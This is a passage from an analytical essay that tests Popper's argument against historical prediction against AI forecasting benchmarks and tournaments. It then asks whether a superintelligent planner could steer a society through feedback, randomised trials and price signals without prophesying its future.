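The speed of the same chips also doubled about every two years, but only until about 2004. An Intel processor ran at 25 million cycles a second in 1989 and at 3.8 billion in 2004. At that rate, speeds would have passed 1,000 billion by 2021, but the fastest desktop processors ran at about 5 billion. Smaller transistors had stopped using proportionately less power, so faster chips would have overheated. In 2004 the two trends looked equally regular, and only somebody who knew about the heat problem had a reason to trust one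 more than the other.

Rates can also mislead when the problems change. In October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 open mathematical problems it had given to a model, and 63 per cent of those results were full solutions (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). An earlier announcement had given a success rate of 45 per cent. Applying that rate to the new problems would have predicted about 1,800 results, nearly five times the actual number. The new problems were presumably harder.

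### Masrani and Daniel

In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Vaden Masrani objects to AI forecasts because trends, unlike laws, can stop. Max Daniel replies that climate and AI forecasts differ in degree, not in kind. He grants that Popper may be right that the future can't be predicted in some technical sense. But he argues that economic development is unpredictable in that sense too, and it doesn't follow that people should do nothing about it.

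Masrani accepts extrapolation over limited distances, but he gives "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction (AGI is a machine about as capable as people at most intellectual tasks). Perone's criticism is milder. He objects only to futurists presenting "exponential laws" as science, not to their making predictions. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* puts forecasts of runaway machine intelligence on the border between prophecy and what Popper called technological prediction, which tells people what will follow if they take certain steps.

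Masrani and Daniel both cite *The Population Bomb* (1968), in which the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Daniel takes it as evidence that short-range planning has a terrible record, and Masrani as an example of treating a trend as a law. But new varieties of wheat were already growing in India when the book came out, and the 1968 harvest was about a third larger than the previous record. Ehrlich underrated knowledge that people already had, so Popper's argument about future knowledge doesn't excuse his mistake.

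Climate forecasts are a better test of whether the difference is one of kind. Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 old projections of global temperature in *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (2020). Ten matched what happened, and 14 did after the researchers corrected for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences. So four of the seven misses came from wrong assumptions about those influences, which depend largely on what people do, and the physics was mostly right. Masrani doubts many climate predictions that reach eighty or a hundred years ahead, and chiefly trusts those that follow from basic physics such as the greenhouse effect. His distinction therefore falls within climate science, roughly as Daniel's view would lead one to expect.

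### ARC-AGI-3 and what forecasters expected

Recent AI progress tests both of them. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test that puts the player in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The same model scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, which is still a large rise in eight months.

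The best records of what forecasters expected are for earlier AI tests. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI models would reach on four benchmarks by June 2022. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compares the forecasts with the results. The forecasters expected a best score of about 13 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, but the actual figure was 50 per cent. They also underestimated progress on a test of general knowledge and, by a couple of points, on recognizing actions in videos. The models did worse than forecast only at classifying deliberately distorted images.

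*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2023) describes a 2022 tournament that asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median answer was 2030 among specialists and 2035 among superforecasters, people with outstanding records on other questions. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Masrani's warning that trends can stop did not help here, because the forecasters' largest errors came from underestimating the speed of progress. His fifty-year example also looks much less like nonsense now that models answer questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. Daniel seems to be right on the logical point, because people scored these forecasts and measured how far off they were, which nobody can do with a nonsensical prediction. But a forecast that is off by ten years in thirteen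 is of limited use to a government, and what Daniel calls a difference of "degree" can be very large. Szilard's nuclei illustrate the problem too, since the past rate is a poor guide to any process that speeds up its own growth.

### Better forecasters than these

All of these forecasters were human, and most knew about as much as the people whose discoveries they were trying to foresee. Their errors are therefore weak evidence about a forecaster that knows far more than the discoverers.

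A machine that had read everything and judged each idea on its merits might have given nuclear power quite good odds in 1934. That year Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and split it without realizing it. The same year, the German chemist Ida Noddack suggested in print that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but physicists ignored her. Most of what Hahn and Strassmann needed was available four years before they discovered fission. No one had yet counted the neutrons that a splitting nucleus gives off, but a good physicist could have guessed that it would release some, because heavy nuclei contain proportionately more neutrons than lighter ones.

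However, we remember Noddack's suggestion because it was right. The journals of 1934 also contained many wrong suggestions, and the machine would have had to distinguish hers from those without knowing which would prove correct.

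## Tournaments and benchmarks that test AI forecasters

Researchers can test AI systems by asking them and skilled people the same questions about events that haven't happened yet, then comparing their answers with what happens.

### Scoring one forecast

A Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0.

According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the top human and AI forecasters said in the summer of 2026 that AI had only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven famous mathematical questions with a prize of a million dollars each. The November proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis made with Claude settled one of them, so on that question the forecasters scored

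(0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025.

If no AI had solved a problem, the same forecast would have scored 0.0025.

A score of 0.9025 looks terrible, but a single question can't show whether a forecaster is any good. Suppose she says 5 per cent on twenty questions, and one of the twenty events happens. Her average is

(19 × 0.0025 + 0.9025) / 20 = 0.0475,

and her probabilities were exactly right, since one event in twenty is what 5 per cent means. Testers therefore need hundreds of questions, and they have to wait for the answers.

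### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Nobody knows the answers yet, so no model can have memorised them. Software writes half of the questions from public data series. One was whether a measure of expected inflation would be higher in a year. The other half come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. One of those was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025.

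The institute compares the models with superforecasters, using a score on which 0 is perfect and always saying 50 per cent earns 0.25. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?* The superforecasters' score was 68 per cent lower than 0.25, and GPT-4.5's was 60 per cent lower. The leading models had already overtaken the general public. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, similarly found that models were ahead of the crowd and well behind the experts on 464 questions from another source.

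Bastani and his co-authors then fitted a straight line to the models' scores, which were improving by about 0.016 a year. They projected that the models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reported that the gap was 0.017 in January 2026 and that the projected date was still November. It projected that the models would draw level in June on the questions from data series and in August on the market questions.

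The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) ranks a system from the company Cassi AI first among AI systems. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed between them about 41 per cent of the time. The figure was about 15 per cent for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, which is weaker support for parity but not enough to reject it. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on data-series questions in May, and Cassi's system was now the first AI to rank above them on market questions.

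So parity came four months earlier than the trend line projected, and about a month early on each kind of question. The comparison slightly favors the models, because the line projected when the scores would be equal, while the July announcement reported only that the available data don't show a clear difference between them. Even so, an extrapolation of the kind Popper distrusted was off by only a few months, and like most forecasts of AI progress, it underestimated the pace.

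### Old human scores and market prices

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputed the announcement in *Not So Fast*. The human scores date from a single round in July 2024, when the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers. They normally work in teams and revise as news comes in, and controlled research has found that teams beat individuals. The institute concedes that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also objects that some "market" questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, can be answered with little more than a sports database.

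The more serious problem is that entrants can copy the market's forecasts. ForecastBench's main leaderboard lets them see the market's current probability for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market probabilities in its prompt.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 entrants with the market price. The price was reliably better than 442 of them, and none reliably beat it after Dominus corrected for the few that would look good by luck among so many. The institute's own models scored 51.5 without seeing the price, on a scale where always forecasting 50 per cent scores 50. When given the price, they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by repeating it unchanged.

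Dominus's main comparison is a little harder on forecasters than it sounds, because it uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, about ten days newer than the price given in the question. But three-quarters of the leaderboard entries also did no better than the older price. The two strongest entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, each beat the market when Dominus tested them separately. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on their 57 settled market questions, against the market's 0.100.

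This matters for Popper's argument because a market price roughly summarises what the people betting know, which is part of K_S(t), the society's knowledge in the notation of the teacher and her class. A forecaster that merely matches the price may be very accurate without showing that it knows anything the society doesn't. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast the US central bank's interest-rate decisions as well as the market did. According to its own explanations, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers, which suggests where its accuracy came from.

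### Metaculus's tournaments

The forecasting site Metaculus compares AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters by giving both the same questions in the same months and hiding the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It then combines the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions into a team.

The score depends on how much probability each team gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it *b* and the professionals gave it *h*, the bots' score on a yes-or-no question is

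100 × ln(*b* / *h*).

A score of zero means the bots and the professionals did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. A score of −20 corresponds to the bots giving 49 per cent where the professionals gave 60. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) lists the average score for each season in which the two teams competed.

| Season | Bots' average score | Clear win for the professionals? |
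|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

For a year the bots showed no clear improvement, and then most of the gap between them and the professionals closed between mid-2025 and spring 2026. In the summer the professionals led by only 0.26 points, which is equivalent to giving 60 per cent where the bots gave 59.8. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 93 per cent of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, compared with nine in the spring.

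The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on political questions, but he has since changed his mind. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest. He has worked with a company that builds such bots, so he has an interest in the matter, as Good Judgment does on the other side.

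Typical spring questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. Few of the answers could depend on a discovery that nobody had thought of, so *q*, the chance in the earlier arithmetic that an unlisted discovery arrives in time to matter, was close to zero. In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells its own bots to favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for a question that closes in three months, but it would have misled anyone forecasting the twentieth century from 1900.

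Performance also depends on the subject. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) found that giving models recent news improved their forecasts in some fields and worsened them in others, partly because the models put too much weight on rumours.

### Predicting the results of research

Predicting scientific results comes closer to what Popper said nobody could do. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes BrainBench, a test that pairs summaries of recent journal articles with copies altered so that the experiment came out differently. Models and neuroscientists had to pick the real version. The models were right 81 per cent of the time and the 171 scientists 63 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the result, so they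 were also using the background and methods. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the articles.

Researchers had already designed and run these experiments, and the test listed both possible results. The task resembles forecasting the heart-drug trial, where anyone can list the possible outcomes in advance. It shows that a machine can be better than specialists at predicting how such experiments tend to turn out, but it doesn't require the machine to come up with the experiments.

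Later tests have given mixed results on whether models are more accurate when they are more confident. *SciPredict* (2026) contains 405 tasks drawn from recent work in physics, biology and chemistry. Models got about 20 per cent right, and did no better on the ones they were confident about. Human experts were right about 5 per cent of the time on outcomes they thought unpredictable without running the experiment, and about 80 per cent of the time on those they thought most predictable. A planner could make good use of the experts' forecasts, because the experts could tell which ones to trust. The models tested on BrainBench, however, were more often right when they were more confident, so models seem able to judge the reliability of their forecasts on only some kinds of question.

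*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on experiments that nobody had yet run. AI models proposed 288 changes to machine-learning programs, and five models predicted how each change would affect the program's score. The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82 per cent of the time, and its predictions shared about half their variation with the real results. Its predictions were nearly perfect for a task about spotting abusive comments and much poorer for one about dog breeds. All five models underestimated how much the scores would change. The ideas were only modestly new, as a typical one was to add a second model and average its predictions with the first's, and the forecasters were again given the ideas rather than having to come up with them.

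In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,760 scientific advances from 2024 to early 2026 and asked models whether each would happen, when, and by what approach. GPT-5.4 chose the right approach from a list of four 79 per cent of the time. It was right about whether the advance would happen 49 per cent of the time, and would have scored 57 per cent by always answering no. The dates it predicted were on average nine and a half months too late.

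This result is roughly the reverse of what Popper's argument would suggest, since the argument rules out forecasts of a discovery's content but allows forecasts of its occurrence. Much of the explanation is in the wording of the questions. Someone who had read the published paper included the right approach among the options, so the model had the same kind of help from hindsight as the player in MacIntyre's example of the Gettysburg game. When the models had to propose an approach themselves, GPT-5.4's answers scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to the real one.

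The questions about whether a result would occur also described the result in detail. One was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that drugs favouring one step in the working of an opioid receptor strengthen morphine's pain relief in mice without worsening its effects on breathing. GPT-5.4 predicted that they would not, reasoning that such a narrow finding was unlikely to appear by then, but it did. A model can fail to predict such a specific finding and still forecast quite well that somebody will find a safer painkiller.

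Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, tested whether models could predict the ideas themselves. A model read the machine-learning papers on one of 52 topics up to a certain date and named five ideas that researchers would pursue next. Another model checked whether papers from the following few months matched any of them. With the best method, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B had at least one match in 95 per cent of cases, and the stronger GPT-4.1 did in 76 per cent.

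Li and colleagues found that the small model's forecasts were broader, and a broad forecast is easy to match when a topic produces about 300 papers in the period. The small model's advantage is therefore unlikely to come from a better understanding of the future of research. The researchers don't attribute the whole difference to breadth, and they add that a model may have been trained on some of the later papers. But a forecast that somebody will combine two popular techniques is close to a forecast of occurrence, even if it looks like a forecast of content.

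None of these tests requires a model to produce a radically new concept, in MacIntyre's sense, and it is hard to see how one could, because a full answer would count as research. The models that proved VP ≠ VNP may have written down something that human mathematicians would otherwise have found in ten years. If so, that is a better example of a machine reaching part of people's future knowledge early than anything in a forecasting benchmark.

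### Forecasts that depend on an action

Someone who wants to steer a society needs to know what will happen if it does one thing rather than another, and such conditional questions are harder than questions about whether something will happen. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions about a year before he wrote, and that the models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. People at the institute expected the models to improve gradually, thought they were still behind the best superforecasters, and were preparing a better test.

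Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose one harvest in five is bad, and a government releases grain from its reserve after nine in ten bad harvests but only one in ten good ones. Releasing grain lowers the chance of a food riot from 50 to 30 per cent after a bad harvest, and from 10 to 5 per cent after a good one. Of the years with a release, 69 per cent have had bad harvests, so the chance of a riot in such a year is

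0.69 × 0.30 + 0.31 × 0.05 ≈ 0.22.

In a year without a release it is only about 0.11. A forecaster who correctly says that riots are twice as likely when the government releases grain has told it nothing about whether to release grain. If the government released grain every year, the chance would be

0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10,

and if it never did, 0.18.

To get useful figures instead of misleading ones, the forecaster has to separate the good harvests from the bad. Alexander points out that ten such yes-or-no factors produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which would exhaust a human team but which a machine could easily handle. That works only if the list includes the factors that matter. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

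Causal forecasts are hard to check because history happens only once. The institute therefore uses Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. A researcher can load a saved game, change one decision, and play on many times to see how the outcomes differ. It is unknown how well skill at this carries over to real countries, but the game may show whether a model is much worse at causal questions than at ordinary ones.

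Bansal and colleagues mention earlier work in which models overestimated the size of effects in social-science experiments, though their own study found the opposite for machine learning. A planner that inherited the tendency to overestimate would expect too much from each of its policies, but it could correct this by comparing its forecasts with the results.

Long-range forecasts have barely been tested. ForecastBench has included the question of whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, but the answers can't be scored yet, and a fifty-year forecast made today can't be scored until 2076. There is little evidence about human forecasters either. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting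 which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move.

### Is there a ceiling?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think much of the remaining error is irreducible, so good human forecasters are already close to the limit.

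The Brier score shows what such a limit would look like. If an event's true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *f*, her expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

A forecaster can reduce the second term to zero by getting the probability right, but she can't reduce the first. If every question had a true chance of 0.9, no forecaster could expect a Brier score below 0.09.

But the "true chance" depends on what the forecaster can know. Suppose that among a hundred events to which people correctly give 90 per cent, a better-informed forecaster can see that 75 are certain and that the other 25 have a 60 per cent chance. The overall rate is still 90 per cent. Her expected score is

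0.25 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.06,

a third lower than theirs. What looks like pure chance to one forecaster may be partly ignorance, so the human score doesn't show where the limit is.

Sebastian Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) argues that a better algorithm can't make up for missing data. It was a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a machine might rapidly make itself far more intelligent. Dominus's figures give Benthall some support. The market's score improved from 0.084 to 0.077 over the ten days before forecasts were due, which suggests that recent news improves forecasts a good deal, however well a forecaster reasons. But much existing information goes unused, as Noddack's suggestion about uranium did in 1934, and a superintelligence could also collect more.

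Chaos limits even a well-informed forecaster. If small errors in a system double every two days, measuring its starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten doublings, or twenty days. Nobody knows how fast errors grow in a society, though for some things, such as the number of seventy-year-olds, they hardly grow at all. Kaj Sotala reviewed research on expertise in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017). He accepted that prediction has limits but concluded that AI could still improve substantially on people.

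The scores so far are consistent with both views. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held up, since the best systems have matched the best people but not clearly passed them. But the bots closed most of a 20-point gap in under a year, and two seasons of close scores on Metaculus are too few to show that they have stopped improving. The superforecasters' lead over the market also suggests that forecasts could still improve on what most people knew.

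A superintelligence of the kind Benthall and Sotala were discussing would be far more capable than the systems in these tests, which forecast about as well as the best people or worse, mostly on events less than a year away. Chess programs caught up with the best players in the 1990s and then became much stronger. Programs for noughts and crosses could only match careful players, because two careful players always draw. Short-range forecasting may be more like noughts and crosses, with little room to improve, on questions where a market already has good information, and more like chess on questions where the evidence exists but nobody has put it together.

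## Planning arguments: whether steering a society requires predicting it

Popper's argument is about prediction, but a planner wants a particular result and may not much care how it comes about. A planner who kept correcting a society's course might bring it to a chosen goal without having predicted how it would get there. In that case, a superintelligence could steer a society even if Popper is right that future knowledge cannot be predicted.

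### What a thermostat needs to know

A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather. It measures the temperature and turns the boiler on when the room is colder than the target and off when it is warmer. If somebody opens a window, the thermostat responds to the drop in temperature without any information about its cause. Engineers call this feedback control, because the result of each action feeds back into the choice of the next.

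Thermostats still depend on a little prediction. They work because the room will warm if the boiler runs, and that is a conditional prediction of the kind Popper allowed. If an electrician wires the thermostat backwards, the boiler will come on when the room is hot and stay on. Whoever chose the boiler also had to know roughly how cold the winters get, since a small one can't keep the room at 20 degrees in a hard frost.

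The target has to stay put as well, the reading has to be recent, and the correction has to work faster than the disturbance grows. Suppose an infection doubles every three days and the health ministry gets its test results two weeks late. When its figures show 100 cases, the true number is about

100 × 2^(14/3) ≈ 2,500.

Contact tracing might have contained the outbreak in the ministry's figures, but it will probably fail against the real one.

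Old readings cause trouble even when nothing is growing. Suppose grain has cost £8 a tonne too much for two years running. Each year the government learns the previous year's gap, and it moves next year's price by that amount in the opposite direction. The gap then runs

8, 8, 0, −8, −8, 0, 8, 8, …

and never settles, because the government keeps correcting errors that have already gone. If it moves the price by only half the gap it sees, the sequence is

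8, 8, 4, 0, −2, −2, −1, 0, 0.5, …

and the price soon stays close to the target. The government does better by doing less, and at no point does it forecast a harvest.

### Foreseeing who will win

A planner may also foresee the end of a process without foreseeing the steps in between. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, asks what it means for a weak chess player to believe that Garry Kasparov is brilliant. The weak player can't predict Kasparov's next move. He would guess whatever move looks best to himself, just as he would for a lesser grandmaster. But he can predict that Kasparov will win.

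Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict a single turn, but you can predict that you will arrive, and you would predict the same if the friend lived on the other side of town. You only need to know that he wants you to catch your flight, can drive, and knows the streets.

The argument also applies when forecasters predict their own success. Before a game, Kasparov doesn't know what moves he will make, because he hasn't thought of them yet, but he can reasonably expect to beat most opponents. Similarly, a superintelligence that can't foresee its own inventions might have good reason to expect to double a country's harvest, if it has usually met similar goals before.

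Handicap games give some idea of what else such a forecast depends on. Chess engines beat everyone on equal terms, so their developers let them start with pieces missing. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that a version of the engine Leela playing without a knight beat Hikaru Nakamura, then the world number two, 14 to 2 in games of a few minutes each. Nakamura later played a version that started without a rook, which is worth more than a knight. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, says Nakamura expected the bigger handicap to make more difference and was surprised to lose again, 9.5 to 4.5.

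In 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could finish ahead over 30 games against a version of Leela that gave up its queen in return for a knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the bot took over 86 per cent of the points in its first 300 games against such players, so Kaufman allowed them an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the best fast players in the world, won by 20 to 14 after a losing score on his first day.

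A forecast based only on Leela's greater skill would have been wrong about Xiong's match, and one based only on the size of the handicap would have been wrong about nearly all the others. The result also depended on the time limit, and Kaufman is sure that Leela's scores would fall with every minute added. A superintelligence that began with few allies and little machinery would also start at a disadvantage, and nobody has a record of such cases to estimate its odds from.

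Strong players can also misjudge their own prospects. In a 2025 game between two engines, Stockfish rated its position as almost certainly winning. But Leela had found a way to wall off its king, and the game was drawn after 132 moves, though Stockfish still won the match.

### Yampolskiy's proof and Deutsch's objection

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offers a proof that people cannot predict what a superintelligence will do. A person who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the machine. That contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as more intelligent than any person.

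Yampolskiy's proof works only if "predict" means predicting every action. A beginner can foresee that Kasparov will recapture a queen without being a grandmaster. Yampolskiy accepts most of this. He limits his claim to predicting specific actions "precisely and consistently" and allows that people can do better than chance. He also notes that the developers of Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, knew it would try to win but not what it would play. His proof is therefore compatible with the chess argument.

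The proof also concerns people predicting a machine, and does not rule out a machine predicting people, as steering a society requires. It matters more for anyone trying to supervise a superintelligence, who might know what outcome the system was heading toward and still be unable to check its plan step by step.

A superintelligence would have the same trouble predicting its successors. Yampolskiy cites Vinge's Principle, which says that an agent designing another agent has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the new agent will do. A machine that kept improving itself could not foresee its later decisions, so to stay on course it would have to make sure that each new version had the same goals.

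Nick Bostrom, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, applies the chess argument to all later history. He suggests that superintelligences would reshape the world to suit their values, and would get those values from the people who built them. A forecaster could then list the few sets of values the builders are likely to hold and predict that the world will end up in a state that suits one of them. This assumes that the builders succeed in passing on their values, and that no rival with other values is strong enough to interfere.

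The physicist David Deutsch, an admirer of Popper, rejects forecasts of this sort. According to *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, a critical summary of a talk he gave in Oxford, he argued that we don't know the possible outcomes, the steps towards them or the choices people will have, so the concept of probability doesn't apply to such a future. The summary counters with the chess argument that we can know a good chess program will win without knowing its moves.

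A defender of Deutsch can reply that chess is a special case, because its rules never change and every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, however original the play. In a society that creates knowledge, new ideas change what people can do. For example, British canal companies in the 1820s had good engineers and a clear aim, but they later lost their traffic to the railways.

A planner can put odds on a single outcome, as with the heart-drug trial, even though Deutsch is right that nobody can list all the possible futures of a society. For example, "fewer than one child in a hundred will die before the age of five" will be true or false of a country in 2060, whatever people discover in the meantime. Deutsch makes broad forecasts himself. According to the summary, he expects technical progress to continue indefinitely and the good side to progress faster than the bad.

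### Popper's case against planning everything at once

Popper's objections to planning in *The Poverty of Historicism* don't depend on the unpredictability of knowledge. He contrasted two kinds of planner. The "piecemeal" engineer changes one institution at a time, "carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved" (quoted in Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy*). The utopian or "holistic" engineer tries to remodel all of society from a blueprint.

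Piecemeal reform is a kind of feedback control. Unlike a thermostat, the reformer states beforehand what she expects each reform to do, so she can learn from a bad result that a particular belief was false.

The holistic planner loses this advantage. Suppose a government raises teachers' pay and lengthens the school day in the same year, and test scores rise by 6 points. If the effects of the two measures are *a* and *b*, and nothing else has changed, the government knows only that

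*a* + *b* = 6.

If a government raises pay and lengthens the day at the same time, and the result is a gain of 6 points, each measure may have added 3. Or the pay rise may have added 8 and the longer day taken away 2, in which case the government should go back to the shorter day. A plan with fifty measures has fifty unknown effects. Popper thought the planner would face so many unexpected repercussions that he would have to improvise, which Popper called "unplanned planning". The planner would also need great power, and people who fear a government don't tell it what has gone wrong.

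A superintelligence could avoid some of this problem. It could raise pay in a quarter of the school districts, lengthen the school day in another quarter, do both in a third group and neither in the rest, choosing the districts at random. Comparing the four groups would show the effect of each measure and whether the two work differently together. With enough districts, it could test many measures at once. So Popper's objection applies to reforms whose effects nobody can separate, rather than to large programmes as such. It still applies to anything a country has only one of, such as a currency or a constitution.

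Popper found it hard to say which programmes were piecemeal. According to his biographer Malachi Hacohen, Popper counted at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal when he wrote the book, though the Soviet state later collectivised farming and millions starved.

An Econlib essayist doubts that governments learn much even from small reforms. He borrows the writer David Epstein's distinction between "kind" settings, where the rules are stable and feedback is quick and accurate, and "wicked" ones, where the rules shift and feedback is late or misleading. Porsche has refined one sports car for decades in a kind setting. He argues that American health care grew out of a series of piecemeal fixes and is now a mess.

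The contrast is fair, though health care is an imperfect test of Popper's method. Congress, insurers, employers and hospitals have all adjusted the system, often for opposite reasons, and conflicting adjustments can produce erratic results even if the method is sound. A superintelligence acting alone would at least have one target, and it might learn the results sooner.

A planner that steers by feedback would still need accurate readings, and people have more reason to distort a government's readings than a thermostat's. The psychologist Donald Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, observed that planned projects often miss their intended effects, and warned that the more officials rely on a statistic, the more reason people have to distort it. After President Nixon announced a crackdown on crime, for instance, police forces recorded serious offences as minor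 ones.

### Knowledge in many heads

Popper also thought that a central planner could never gather the information needed to plan well. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2014), he wrote that "it is easy to centralize power but impossible to centralize all the knowledge" that people hold separately. Because a planner can't find out what so many people think and want, Popper expected the planner to make them more alike through education and propaganda.

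His friend Friedrich Hayek, the economist who was then editing *Economica*, made a similar argument about markets in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). In Hayek's example, if a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for the metal, the price goes up, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why. The price is a feedback signal, and no single person needs all the information behind it. Popper was more concerned with political power than with prices, but both thought that a society's knowledge exists only in pieces held by different people.

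Economists disagree about whether AI could gather the scattered knowledge that Hayek thought a central planner could not. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this obstacle in two ways. It turns know-how that only the worker on the spot had into data that a company can store and move, and it lets one decision-maker process far more information. They think both changes favour central control. Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the Feasibility of Technosocialism*, argue that more computing power doesn't solve the problem, because the knowledge a planner needs doesn't exist until people trade things they own.

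They may both be right, about different kinds of knowledge. A courier knows which offices have a side door that opens early, and a phone that records his route can pass this on. But a family may have no idea what it would give up to keep its second car until the price of petrol doubles, so a planner can't find out by asking. A machine might still predict the family's choice, much as Lloyd's wife knew what he would order for lunch while he was still studying the menu. Where it couldn't, it could let people trade and adjust its plans to the resulting prices. A superintelligence could therefore steer a society without centralising all knowledge, as long as it left people free enough to keep producing the signals it needed.

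### How reliable a forecast has to be

How much foresight a planner needs depends on what a mistake costs. Let *G* be the gain if a measure works and *L* the loss if it fails, including the cost of undoing it. The measure is worth trying, on average, if its chance of working is greater than

*L* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose a new way of teaching reading would bring a gain of 10 if it works and a loss of 2 if it fails, since schools could go back to the old way the next year. The government should try it if the chance of success is above 2/12, or about 17 per cent. Releasing a foreign animal that might eat a crop pest could also bring a gain of 10, but nobody can recall the animal once it has spread, so the loss might be 50. The chance of success would then have to be above 50/60, or about 83 per cent. Queensland released cane toads in 1935 to protect its sugar cane from beetles. The toads did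 little about the beetles and are still spreading across Australia.

Steering a society therefore takes much less foresight than prophesying its future. A planner needs either an easy way to undo mistakes or a conditional forecast reliable enough for the stakes. Current AI systems have done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, so a government taking their advice would do well to prefer measures it can reverse.

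A superintelligence with better conditional forecasts could safely try more. But planners get the least practice with the measures that need the best forecasts. It could improve its forecasts about reading lessons by trying a hundred kinds, whereas it could replace a country's currency perhaps once in a generation.

### What counts as winning

The goal of chess is fixed before the game, and nothing the players discover while playing will change it, whereas a society's goals change as people learn new things. Suppose you forecast that you will reach the airport because a friend is driving you there, but halfway through the trip he hears on the car radio that your flight is cancelled. He turns round because there is no longer a reason to go, so your forecast fails even though he drives well and still wants to help you.

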